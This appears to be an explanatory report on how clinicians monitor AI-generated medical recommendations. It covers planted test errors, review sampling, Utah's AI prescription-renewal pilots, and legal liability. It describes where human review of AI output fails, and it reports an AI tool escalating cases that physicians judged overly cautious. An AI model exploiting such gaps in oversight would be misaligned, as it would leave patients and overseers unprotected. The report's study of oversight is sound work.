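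A traffic light that marks AI recommendations red or green can make review worse if it marks too many errors green. Suppose reviewers catch 30% of errors without a light. With one, they catch 60% of the errors marked red, because they slow down, but only 10% of those marked green, because they relax. If the light marks 80% of errors red, reviewers catch 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50% of all errors. If it marks only 40% red, they catch 30%, the same as with no light, and if it marks fewer than that, they catch less than they would without it. The 60% and 10% are guesses, but the risk is real, since readers in the British breast-screening study found fewer of the cancers that the AI had not marked than they did unaided. A practice that installs a traffic light should therefore keep checking a random sample of the recommendations marked green, and should avoid describing them with words such as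 "safe".

### Planting known errors

Airports check more directly whether people are still looking. Software projects images of guns, knives and bombs onto X-ray images of passengers' bags, and tells the security officer at once that the threat was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that officers typically detect 80% to 90% of these images. At many airports, EU rules require officers who fall below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

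A practice can do the same with seeded test cases, which are AI recommendations with a known error placed among the real ones. These measure reviewer sensitivity directly, which ordinary work can't do because nobody knows how many real errors a reviewer has missed. The table gives the sensitivity estimates from 20 planted errors, with 95% Wilson intervals.

| Planted errors caught | Estimated sensitivity | 95% interval |
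|---|---|---|
| 6 of 20 | 30% | 15% to 52% |
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 39% to 78% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |

Twenty cases are enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches most errors from one who catches few, but not to rank colleagues. If one clinician catches six and another twelve, the difference could be due to chance. Pooling results gives a more precise estimate. If five clinicians review 20 cases each and catch 30 of the 100 between them, the interval narrows to 22% to 40%, or slightly wider if the clinicians differ a lot. A small practice should usually report one figure for the whole team.

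The estimate depends on which errors the practice plants. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI ratings of teaching videos, experts caught 44% of planted errors overall, but 29% of the smallest and 55% of the largest. A practice that plants only tenfold overdoses will overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch. Since most severe errors are omissions, perhaps 16 of the 20 cases should leave out something necessary, such as a blood test or a question about pregnancy. A reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 20, so the practice also needs to count the sound recommendations each reviewer rejects. In *EduPanel*, the experts objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

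Planted errors also need to be realistic. Security officers judged that about a third of the projected images at one European airport looked artificial or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. An officer can learn to spot such fakes without getting better at spotting guns. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners, which is hard to reconcile with detecting 80% to 90% of test images, although the figures come from different screeners and kinds of test. The best source for planted errors is the practice's own past mistakes, with the patients' details replaced.

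### Does planting errors also improve attention?

Adding known errors to the recommendations clinicians review may help them catch real ones, because people who meet more errors expect more. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary displays. In one version, the researchers mixed in another 50 displays that all contained a T and were followed by feedback, and students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. In a later experiment with two targets, detection rose from 68% to 76%.

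When the students searched for both Ts and Os but all the planted targets were Ts, they got better at finding Ts but not Os. If the only errors a practice plants are drug interactions, its reviewers may likewise get better at noticing interactions but not missing blood tests.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, found a similar effect on a platform where people label medical images. Abnormal blood cells made up 20% of the images that needed labels. Labellers also saw images with known answers and received feedback on them. When the researchers raised the share of abnormal cells in these feedback images from 20% to 50%, labellers missed fewer abnormal cells in the images that needed labels, though a larger share of their mistakes were false alarms. However, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting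 test cases did not improve detection over having two people read each image.

A practice is unlikely to plant enough errors to change reviewers' expectations much. Becker's 50 extra displays raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. If a practice with 600 recommendations a quarter and a 2% error rate adds 20 planted errors, the share of faulty items rises from 2% to about 5%. The main benefit is measuring how often reviewers catch errors. Reviewing the planted cases takes roughly an hour a quarter at three minutes per case, and writing good ones takes several more hours.

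Caruso and colleagues found that telling people the right answer after every item made them more reluctant to report rare targets, probably because the right answer was nearly always that no target was present. The practice should therefore tell reviewers which planted errors they caught or missed, but not give them feedback every time they approve a sound recommendation.

### Keeping planted errors away from patients

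Evans's team gave each inserted mammogram an invented name, birth date and identification number, and blocked it from any official report. The radiologists had agreed to take part, and a radiologist who tried to file an abnormal report learned at that point that the case was a test. None of them reported recognising an inserted case beforehand. A medical practice needs stricter rules, because an approved renewal can go to a pharmacy within seconds:

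1. Use an invented patient with no pharmacy, phone number or message address. Never put a false fact into a real patient's chart, even for an hour.
2. Block every order, message and bill for that patient in the software, and try the block with a harmless item before planting an error.
3. Tell the reviewer that the case was a test as soon as they approve or reject it, so that nobody spends the afternoon trying to phone an invented patient.
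4. Give one person a list of the planted cases. That person checks the same day that each one is closed and that nothing has left the practice.
5. Stop planting cases if anything gets past the block, or if a real patient has to wait longer because of a test.

The practice should tell reviewers that it plants test cases, but not when. It must also exclude these cases when it calculates the tool's error rates.

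Some record systems cannot block orders reliably, and clinicians in a small practice may spot an invented patient because they know everybody on the list. The safer alternative is to give reviewers a batch of old cases in a separate test session, though the result will probably overstate how well they perform in ordinary work. In Evans's study, radiologists found the same cancers 70% of the time in ordinary work and 88% of the time in a test session.

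### Writing down a judgement first

An auditor should make their own decision about the case before seeing the AI's recommendation, and a clinician who reviews recommendations before release can do the same. The software hides the recommendation until the clinician has typed a decision.

People seem to stick to a judgement once they have made it. The experts in *EduPanel* could revise their ratings after seeing the AI's. They changed 21% of their ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. The researchers classed only 17% of the changes made where the AI was wrong as misdirected by the AI. This reluctance to change protects well against bad advice, but it also means that the experts made little use of good advice, which is a serious drawback if the tool is better than the reviewer.

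Working out every answer independently takes clinicians time and removes much of the tool's benefit. One extra minute on each of 200 recommendations a month comes to more than three hours. It therefore makes sense to reserve this method for high-risk decisions, such as renewals of drugs that need blood tests. Even then, a tired clinician can type "renew" in every box without considering each case.

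Requiring clinicians to enter a fact from the chart may work better than requiring them to give an opinion. For example, before approving lisinopril, the clinician would enter the date and value of the latest potassium result from any source. This takes a few seconds if the result is easy to find, and the clinician can't do it honestly without looking. A colleague can later compare the entry with the chart, and a value copied from the old laboratory table would show that the reviewer had not opened the letter. No trial of AI recommendations has established that this works, so a practice that tries it should use planted cases to test it.

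### Fewer and slower reviews

If a clinician has too many recommendations to review properly, the practice can remove some from the queue. Suppose the queue holds 200 recommendations with four serious errors among them. Reviewing them all quickly, at three minutes each, takes ten hours and, at a sensitivity of 30%, catches 1.2 of the errors on average.

Suppose simple rules pick out the 50 riskiest recommendations, and these contain three of the four errors. Reviewing them at ten minutes each takes a little over eight hours and, at a sensitivity of 60%, catches 1.8 errors on average. The remaining time is enough to check ten of the other 150 carefully. Errors also make up 6% of the reviewer's queue instead of 2%, which should weaken the prevalence effect.

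This works only if the rules are good at finding errors. With these figures, the 50 cases must include at least half of the serious errors for the practice to benefit. If the rules don't cover outside letters, the lisinopril renewal will be among the 150 cases that nobody has to review. Whether a practice may release recommendations without review is also a legal question.

The time saved could be used for a second reviewer on the riskiest cases, but the two should not decide by vote. In one of the experiments that Epping and colleagues analysed, students missed 51% of cancerous cells when these made up 10% of the images, and the majority verdict of seven students was even worse. The same arithmetic applies to clinicians. If three reviewers each catch 30% of errors independently, a majority catches only 22%. If one objection is enough to hold a recommendation, they catch 66%, but this takes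 three times as much reviewer time as a single review and produces more false alarms. The real gain would be smaller, because colleagues tend to miss the same things.

Limits on how much one person reviews are common in other screening work. The EU allows airport officers to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a stretch, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* points out that little is known about how performance changes over that time. There is no established limit for AI recommendations, but a practice can start from the time a careful review takes. If a renewal needs three minutes and the clinician has half an hour, the limit is ten. The eleventh goes to a colleague or, if it isn't urgent, waits until the next session.

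### Protected time and freedom to disagree

A limit does little good if the half hour for review falls while patients are waiting. Price, a legal scholar whose proposals appear in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), argues that rushed healthcare leaves little room for careful oversight. Price wants hospitals and regulators to give clinicians clear, limited oversight roles, supported by training and ongoing monitoring.

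The evidence for protected time is mostly indirect. Time pressure makes over-reliance on AI more likely, so removing it should help, but extra time alone does not make people look harder. In one series of experiments, researchers tried seven remedies for the prevalence effect, including forcing people to respond more slowly, and only bursts of common targets with feedback improved detection. Physicians in the first Pakistani trial had 12 minutes per case and still accepted a lot of faulty advice. Protected time is best combined with a specific task, such as opening every letter that has arrived since the last renewal.

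The practice can also make it easier for clinicians to disagree. Rejection should take one click, with a short reason the clinician can choose from a list, and a nurse or assistant can make the follow-up call when it does not need a doctor. The practice should count a rejected renewal as finished work in productivity reports. Managers should ask clinicians to justify overrides only if they ask for the same justification for approvals, and they should not criticize a clinician for holding back a recommendation in good faith if it later proves sound. Catching a dangerous renewal is worth a few unnecessary phone calls, though a clinician who rejects many good recommendations also needs help.

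A practice should also be cautious about using missed test cases to judge individual clinicians. Airports use the scores to decide which officers must retrain, which gives officers a reason to concentrate on recognising the fakes. Twenty planted cases are also too few to judge an individual. The practice can learn more by asking why reviewers missed a case. If three clinicians approved the same renewal because the letter was six clicks away, putting the letter next to the approve button will help patients more than retraining all three.

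## How much clinician review is required, and when can a sample replace it?

No single US rule determines whether a practice with 200 AI-generated recommendations may review only the riskiest 50 and release the other 150 unread. About 40 states have passed laws on how far providers may use AI in clinical care, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

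### What the rules require

Federal law regulates the software more than the people who use it. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation and isn't meant to rely primarily on the recommendation. The FDA explains this test in its guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026. A prescription renewal tool that shows the potassium result and the rule it applied is more likely to pass than one that shows only the word "renew". But the test requires only that the software make this review possible, not that a clinician do it. The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients directly.

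Under California's AB 3030, in force since 2025, a practice that uses generative AI to write a message to a patient about clinical matters must disclose this and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed or certified clinician has read and reviewed the message. Texas's SB 1188, also from 2025, is stricter. Clinicians who use AI for recommendations on diagnosis or treatment must review all records created with it, to the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records, so reviewing only a sample would not comply.

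In 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits US healthcare organisations, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry-led group, published voluntary guidance. They ask organisations to keep monitoring AI tools after adoption and to monitor riskier uses more closely, but they do not prescribe a sample size. The European Union's AI Act puts more of the burden on manufacturers, who must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and override the output. This should make review easier to do well, but these duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. The Texas law instead makes sure that somebody is responsible for doing the review.

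Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that neither state nor federal law technically allows AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah waived its own requirements for a pilot, and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. A practice without such a waiver should assume that a licensed prescriber has to authorise every renewal. It can use sampling to check how well the tool and its reviewers perform, but not to replace that authorisation.

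### Who is liable for a harmful recommendation?

Suppose a clinician approves the lisinopril renewal without opening the hospital letter, and the woman develops a dangerous heart rhythm. In a US malpractice case, the court would ask whether a reasonably careful clinician would have done the same. Following the AI's advice is not a general defence, and the letter was in the practice's files. The practice could also be liable as the clinician's employer.

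The outcome of a claim against the software company is harder to predict. Courts developed product liability mainly for physical goods, have not agreed on when software counts as a product, and have decided few cases about AI clinical advice. The company could also argue that the clinician's approval, rather than its software, caused the harm. A contract may leave the practice with the cost even if the company was partly at fault, so the practice should read the liability terms before it relies on the company's assurances.

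Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported in January 2026 that Doctronic, the company in Utah's renewal pilot, had malpractice insurance holding its AI to the same standard as a physician. But Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 per renewal, the cap would have been $200 for nearly every patient.

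The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026), which runs the pilot, objected to these terms in a May memorandum. It reasoned that Doctronic was in effect exercising clinical judgement, and proposed removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Office now states that participating companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must either insure themselves against it or set aside their own funds.

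Patients in the pilot can still sue, but the physician named on the prescription has some protection from the state regulator. Under the original agreement, published by the Utah Department of Commerce, the licensing division will not enforce certain rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a physician merely for being the named prescriber, as long as the physician does not deal directly with the patient. This protection will matter more if the pilot moves to sampling, because most prescriptions will then carry the name of a physician who has not read the case. If a patient sued, a court would have to decide what that physician owed the patient, which the waiver does not specify.

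### Sampling the work of nurse practitioners

Health systems already let some clinicians work while checking only a sample of their decisions. In more than half of US states, nurse practitioners can practise without a physician's supervision. Others require chart review. Missouri's law on collaborative practice has required physicians to review at least 10% of a nurse practitioner's charts every 14 days, and 20% of those involving controlled substances. Tennessee has required review of 20% of charts every 30 days, plus every chart with a controlled drug. For physician assistants, many states leave the amount of review to a written agreement with a physician or practice.

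These samples are too small to measure rare errors. In Missouri, a nurse practitioner who sees 200 patients in two weeks would have 20 charts reviewed. If 1% of the charts contained a serious error, the physician would have an 18% chance of finding one, even if they caught every error in the charts they read. States accept this because chart review is only one of several safeguards. A nurse practitioner has a graduate degree, has passed a national examination and can lose a licence. Missouri has also required at least a month of practice with the physician continuously present before a nurse practitioner works at a site where the physician is not.

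An AI tool's mistakes can reach more patients than a clinician's. If a nurse practitioner misunderstands a potassium rule, the error affects that person's patients, but a renewal tool that applies the rule wrongly does so for every patient in every practice that uses it. The vendor can also replace the model overnight, whereas a clinician who was careful one month is likely to be careful the next. On the other hand, a correction to the software can reach all patients at once, and a random sample of the tool's work is a better guide to its next case than a sample from a group of very different clinicians would be to theirs.

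The precedent therefore supports moving from close supervision to reviewing a sample, while reviewing all of the riskiest prescriptions, but it is not a reason to copy the 10% or 20% figure.

### Utah's three phases

Utah is trying that progression with software. Its AI office can suspend specific state rules for one company for a limited time, if the agency that enforces them agrees. The office signed its agreement with Doctronic in October 2025, and the service opened to patients around the start of 2026.

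A patient who wants a renewal verifies their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against records of dispensed drugs in Surescripts, a national network. It then asks the patient whether the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but cannot start a drug or change a dose. The formulary (the list of permitted drugs) excludes controlled substances. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician's review at any point.

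The original agreement had three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends approved renewals directly, and physicians review every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month, analyse escalated cases every quarter and review the whole system once a year.

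Press accounts differ on how much clinician review Doctronic's Utah refill pilot requires. Becker's Hospital Review described a review of the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, which was not in the signed agreement. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10% sample in phase two, which would mean about 100 reviews instead of 1,000, and random sampling in phase three. The state's own account in April 2026 supports the signed agreement, describing clinician review of each phase-two prescription soon after it is issued.

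The state has since amended the agreement, and the first press account now looks more accurate. Each group of drugs leaves phase one separately, once it reaches 250 prescriptions and the Office approves. Utah also removed butalbital, used for headaches, and flecainide, used for abnormal heart rhythms, from the list.

### The first five months

Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of requests and escalated the other 28%. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a confirmatory lab result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician then reviewed those cases. Overall, at least one of the two physicians considered renewal appropriate in 97% of the recommended renewals. The physicians judged 31% of the escalations overly cautious.

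For every 100 requests, that means roughly:

| AI's decision | Physicians' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 66 |
| Renew | Second physician agreed after the first wanted more information | 4 |
| Renew | Neither agreed | 2 |
| Escalate | Appropriate | 19 |
| Escalate | Overly cautious | 9 |

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small and does not give the number of cases. If there were 180 recommended renewals (72% of 250), the 95% interval would be 86% to 94.5% for first-reviewer agreement and about 1% to 6% for renewals that neither physician supported.

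The rise from 91% to 97% is weak evidence of safety. Only disagreements went to a second physician, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. In many of these cases, the second physician was also asked the wrong question, which was whether renewal was appropriate given the information the AI had gathered. If the first physician wants a potassium result before renewing lisinopril, the useful next step is to get the result. Another physician's willingness to renew without it doesn't show that the patient's potassium is safe.

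In slides prepared for a licensing board, the State of Utah reported that clinicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. The comparison makes sense in principle because even good physicians differ about renewals, but it is fair only if two physicians independently judge the same randomly selected cases.

In an earlier update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Office reported that after about three months it had received no reports of serious safety incidents from the company or the public. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its AI and the physicians as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. An outside team that tried to make the system fail found possible vulnerabilities to malicious use. The Office judged that the safeguards substantially limited the danger to typical users.

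Physicians were approving every renewal at the time, so the lack of serious incidents reflects the AI and the physicians together and does not show what would happen without physician approval. The Office also had little evidence yet about benefits, because it planned to measure most of them in later phases.

### Objections from physicians

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that each renewal is a clinical decision, in which a prescriber checks for side effects, interactions and whether the dose should change. Without that reassessment, a patient might stay on an outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

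The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), it noted that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal, which it took as assurance that the pilot was already operating safely at the standard of care. It also offered the board a role in reviewing the data and future proposals, and the state and the board later formed a joint working group.

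The state's answer is a reasonable case against immediate suspension, because a physician still reviews every prescription in phase one. It is less convincing as a claim about safety, because physicians caught only about 30% of the faulty drafts in the simulations of message review, and nobody has published how many errors Doctronic's reviewers catch. The board's main concern also applies mostly to the later phases. An AI that can renew a drug but cannot change it may repeatedly approve a tolerable treatment when a physician would have switched to a better one. The patient could then receive worse care even if no single renewal was a serious error.

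The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine physicians, raised a different objection in June, arguing that agreement with physicians does not by itself show that a tool is safe to work alone. Before a tool does so, the College wants independent, peer-reviewed evidence from representative patients, including evidence on whether the tool misses clinically significant problems, wrongly refuses renewals or serves some groups worse than others.

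The College is right about agreement rates, but collecting the evidence it wants would not require years of delay. The state could have independent physicians obtain the full medical records for a random sample of a few hundred renewals the AI recommended, judge each case without seeing the AI's decision, and count the serious errors. Phase one is the best time to do this because the company's physicians are still there to stop some of the errors.

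No independent evaluation was planned when *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* appeared in March. The state has since started one, and *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported wider use of outside evaluators in October. Until Utah publishes the results for Doctronic, the agreement figures depend on the judgments of the company's own physicians.

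The agreement's original 12-month term ended in October 2026. The Office may grant up to two one-year extensions, but neither is automatic, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* do not record a decision. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (November 2026) reports only that Utah had kept the programme and dropped the two drugs.

### Renewing a prescription without the medical record

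The dispute over phase one is partly about the information available to the AI and its reviewers. Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, but does not reliably show laboratory results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses or a hospital's advice to stop a drug. In its May memorandum, the Office accepts that this information matters, especially in long-term treatment, which is what the pilot covers.

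The Office considered three options. It could require Doctronic to retrieve the patient's record or arrange a free telehealth visit, recommend these steps without requiring them, or change nothing. It chose to recommend them, with the company recording why patients decline.

The Office first argued that ordinary renewals also often happen with little information. A covering physician may clear a queue of requests without studying each chart, and telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose earlier records they have never seen. Utah pharmacists may supply an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's authorisation, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. The Office also worried about access, since by one estimate 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. A patient who cannot get a renewal may stop taking the drug, which is also dangerous.

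This point about the alternative is fair, but the comparison needs rates of unsafe renewals for both the AI and the ordinary channels, and the memorandum gives neither. The pharmacist's refill is also a weak precedent, because it is meant to cover a gap until someone can reach the prescriber. The Office concedes that these comparisons are not a complete defence of the pilot.

Its second argument was that the list of permitted drugs already excludes those that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the published list includes lisinopril, metformin, furosemide and levothyroxine, all of which physicians commonly monitor with blood tests. The same memorandum also proposes requiring recent laboratory values for apixaban, a blood thinner, and a blood test within 30 days of the first refill for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug. These requirements would make little sense if the list excluded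 drugs that need monitoring.

The proposed safeguards for particular drugs are more convincing than the general argument. For blood thinners, the AI would ask about bleeding, recent or planned procedures and interacting drugs, and would refer the case to a physician if the patient reported any of these. The patient would also have to see a physician at about day 90. Similar rules for lisinopril would help the woman with high potassium. Currently, Doctronic's AI could recommend renewing her prescription, and a physician reviewing only the AI's information would probably approve it, so the case would count as agreement.

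### Is 250 cases enough?

If physicians find no serious errors in 250 renewals, the 95% upper limit on the serious-error rate is about 1.2%, by the rule of three. This assumes that all 250 patients received a recommendation to renew and that the physicians missed nothing. With the AI recommending renewal for 72% of patients, 250 patients would yield about 180 renewals, and the limit would rise to 1.7%. If the physicians also catch only 30% of serious errors, the limit would be 5.6%.

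A tool that makes serious errors in 1% of renewals therefore has a substantial chance of passing a review of 250 renewals by luck. Reviewers who catch every serious error would find none about 8% of the time, and reviewers who catch 30% of them would find none 47% of the time.

Phase two gives much better evidence. A thousand clean reviews would bring the limit down to 0.3% if reviewers catch every unsafe renewal, and to 1% if they catch 30% of them. But if the true rate is 1%, the AI will send about ten unsafe renewals to pharmacies during this phase. Retrospective review can still protect some of those patients if it happens soon enough. A physician who reads the case the same afternoon can cancel the prescription before the patient collects it, but after a month the harm may already have happened.

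The final phase is the least able to detect change. At 1,000 renewals a month, a 5% sample is 50 cases. If a software update tripled the serious error rate from 1% to 3%, reviewers who catch every serious error would still find none in 22% of months, and reviewers who catch 30% of them would find none in 64%.

The amendment improves the first phase by requiring 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs. Without that requirement, error-free prescriptions for allergy tablets and vitamins could have counted toward ending review of blood thinners. The groups may still be too broad. The original list puts lisinopril in the cardiovascular class with cholesterol drugs, which carry different risks. If one in ten renewals in that group were for lisinopril, physicians would review about 25 of them in phase one. If they found no errors in those 25, the upper limit on the error rate for lisinopril would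 still be 11%.

### Pass marks in the other Utah pilots

Doctronic's original agreement lists what the company must measure, including agreement with physicians, but sets no required level. The later agreements for Legion Health and Nolla Health do. Legion Health renews psychiatric drugs, and Nolla Health's app prescribes acne creams and gels, including to patients who have never used them.

| Pilot | Review before release | Review of every case afterwards | Final phase | Pass mark |
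|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 patients, later 250 prescriptions per drug group | 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | None in the original agreement |
| Legion Health | 250 requests | 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample | Agreement above 98%, then above 99% |
| Nolla Health | 100 patients | 400 patients | At least 10% a month | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |

The figures for Legion come from a briefing by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, and those for Nolla come from HealthDay and Holland & Knight. Doctronic's first-reviewer agreement of 91% would fall below the pass marks for both Legion and Nolla, while its 97% after a second review would meet only Nolla's. How disagreements are counted could therefore decide whether a company advances.

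Legion's first pass mark is reasonably demanding, since exceeding 98% agreement in 250 cases allows at most four disagreements. A tool whose decisions physicians would disagree with 3% of the time in the long run has about a 13% chance of passing, compared with 89% if the rate is 1%. But the test doesn't measure how serious the disagreements are. A tool whose few disagreements all concern harmless wording would be safer than one with half as many that include missed suicidal thoughts.

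Nolla's second condition deals with this more directly. A hard stop is a feature of the case that must send it to a physician, such as pregnancy or severe acne. One missed hard stop prevents the company from advancing, however high its agreement rate. But few such patients may turn up. If ten of the first 100 patients should trigger a hard stop and the system misses 10% of hard stops on average, it has a 35% chance of catching all ten. Seeded test cases would easily solve this, because the company could run hundreds of invented pregnant patients through the system without waiting for real ones.

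Nolla's agreement also does more to make the reviewers independent. Two physicians must approve each prescription in the first phase, and a physician chosen by the medical board oversees the reviews. The risks are lower too, since the creams' likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Nolla's pilot has some of the clearest safeguards even though its drugs are the mildest, probably because Utah learned from the dispute over Doctronic.

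### Live supervision as a first step

Brodeur and colleagues' feasibility study of AMIE, Google's chatbot, used live supervision, which was closer than the supervision in any of Utah's pilots. Utah's reviewers see a case only after the AI has finished asking questions, so a reviewer might not open it until hours after a patient mentions chest pain or suicidal thoughts.

The AMIE supervisors did not have to stop any of the 100 conversations. By the rule of three, up to 3% of similar conversations might still need stopping, so this result alone would not justify leaving the chatbot unsupervised. It could justify moving to the next level of oversight, in which a clinician reads the transcript before anyone acts on it. The AMIE patients already had that protection, because each was due to see a clinician who would make the decisions. A Doctronic patient in phase two has no such appointment, so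 the same number of conversations without a problem should be a weaker justification for reducing oversight there.

### When is a sample enough?

A fixed number such as 250 is a poor criterion because the value of reviewing everything depends on how many serious errors it prevents. Suppose a clinician takes three minutes per renewal and catches 30% of serious errors. The table shows the clinician time needed to review 1,000 renewals before release.

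| Serious error rate | Errors prevented | Clinician hours | Hours per error prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6 | 50 | 8 |
| 1% | 3 | 50 | 17 |
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 50 | 167 |

At 1%, spending 17 hours to prevent a hospital stay or worse is easy to justify. At 0.1%, the same clinician could probably prevent more harm by spending the 167 hours phoning patients with overdue blood tests. A sample becomes the better choice somewhere between these two rates. Practices will differ about where, but they should make the comparison openly instead of basing the decision on the length of the queue.

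The error rate has to be estimated by reviewers who have the full record, do not work for the vendor and have been tested to measure what share of errors they catch. The practice can then use the upper limit on the error rate in the table above. If the estimate is 0.1% but the data are compatible with a rate as high as 2%, the practice should keep reviewing every recommendation.

Even if the average error rate is low, a practice should not move every kind of recommendation from full review to sampling at once. It might start sampling antihistamine recommendations after a few hundred reviews that find no errors, but still have a clinician review every recommendation for a blood thinner. How easily an error can be reversed matters as much as how often errors occur. A weekly check will usually catch a wrong acne cream soon enough, but a patient who loses access to an anti-seizure drug may be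 in danger within days. Checking only a sample after recommendations are released is reasonable only where the practice can find and correct a typical error before it does lasting harm.

The tool must also escalate to a clinician any case it should not handle. Once a practice stops reading every case, escalation becomes the main protection for unusual patients, so the practice should test it separately with cases that ought to trigger it. The threshold for escalation needs care, as Doctronic's data show. Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals, since physicians judged 31% of escalations too cautious. If the company turned all of those escalations into approvals, the share of requests approved would rise from 72% to about 81%.

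That could spare many patients a needless wait. But the additional approvals would come from cases the system had rated doubtful, and physicians judged those cases safe using information the AI had collected. The earlier 72% would not be evidence about these cases. The Office similarly welcomes overcaution in a new system and does not want to rush to remove that caution.

A practice that has moved to sampling based on the record of one model version should go back to reviewing every case when the vendor replaces that version, at least for high-risk recommendations and until the new version has its own record. In Utah's pilots of AI that diagnoses and treats, a severe adverse event also triggers an immediate return to full physician review. A practice can return to full review only if it keeps enough clinician time in reserve, because a clinic that has filled the saved hours with extra appointments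 will have nobody free to do the reviews.

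## What would a full protocol look like in a small practice?

A hypothetical practice has five clinicians and 1,000 AI recommendations a month. A real practice would replace these assumed figures with its own.

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes Stanford Health Care's monitoring scheme. Each plan specifies what to measure, when to review it, who must act if it changes, and what that person should do. A small practice can fit its plan on one page and should write it before the tool goes live, because people are tempted to relax a rule once a popular tool fails to meet it.

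### Sorting the recommendations

The practice first sorts its recommendations by how much harm an error could do and whether anyone could correct it in time.

| Kind of recommendation | Number a month | Worst likely harm | Correctable in time? | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewals of drugs that need blood tests or are dangerous to stop suddenly | 100 | Serious | Often not | Full review before release |
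| Replies about new or worsening symptoms | 100 | Serious | Often not | Full review before release |
| Diagnoses and treatments suggested during a visit | 250 | Serious | Often not | Clinician decides during the visit |
| Other renewals, such as antihistamines | 150 | Usually minor | Usually | Prescriber authorises, then spot check |
| Replies with routine advice, such as how to prepare for a blood test | 400 | Usually minor | Usually, with a second message | Spot check |

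The last row applies only where state law lets the practice send such replies without a clinician reading them first. In Texas, for instance, a clinician might have to review them too. A routine question that also mentions chest pain belongs in the second row, so the tool must recognise such messages and escalate them.

The 200 riskiest renewals and replies take about 33 hours a month at ten minutes each. The other renewals take 7.5 hours at three minutes each. Together, they take about eight hours a month for each clinician, though clinicians would do much of this work even without the AI.

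### The monthly audit

Each month the office manager draws 60 of the 1,000 recommendations at random, including some that clinicians have already reviewed. Drawing 15 a week is better than drawing all 60 at the end of the month, because the practice can find some errors in time to correct them. The auditor scores the AI's original recommendation on the practice's scoring form and separately notes what reached the patient.

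Clinicians never audit recommendations they signed. The simplest arrangement is a circle, in which the first clinician audits the second, the second audits the third, and so on. No two clinicians audit each other, which removes one reason to be lenient. Another clinician re-scores six of the 60 cases, chosen at random, without seeing the auditor's scores. That clinician also checks every serious error that an auditor reports.

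| Task | Clinician hours a month |
|---|---|
| 60 random audits, 10 minutes each | 10 |
| Second review of six random cases and about two reported errors | 1.3 |
| 10 extra audits of suspected weak spots | 1.7 |
| Half-hour meeting of all five clinicians | 2.5 |
| Total | 15.5 |

Ten minutes per case is a reasonable starting estimate. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment of Outpatient Mental Health* (McLeod, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that auditors at Headway, a US network of mental health providers, needed an average of 8.8 minutes to check an intake note against 13 criteria. The auditors were all licensed therapists. At the K Health reviewers' pace of 20 minutes per case, the monthly total would be nearly 29 hours.

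Reading all 400 routine replies before release, at three minutes each, would take 20 hours. The audit therefore takes most of the time the practice saves by not reading them, but it also covers the recommendations that clinicians do review.

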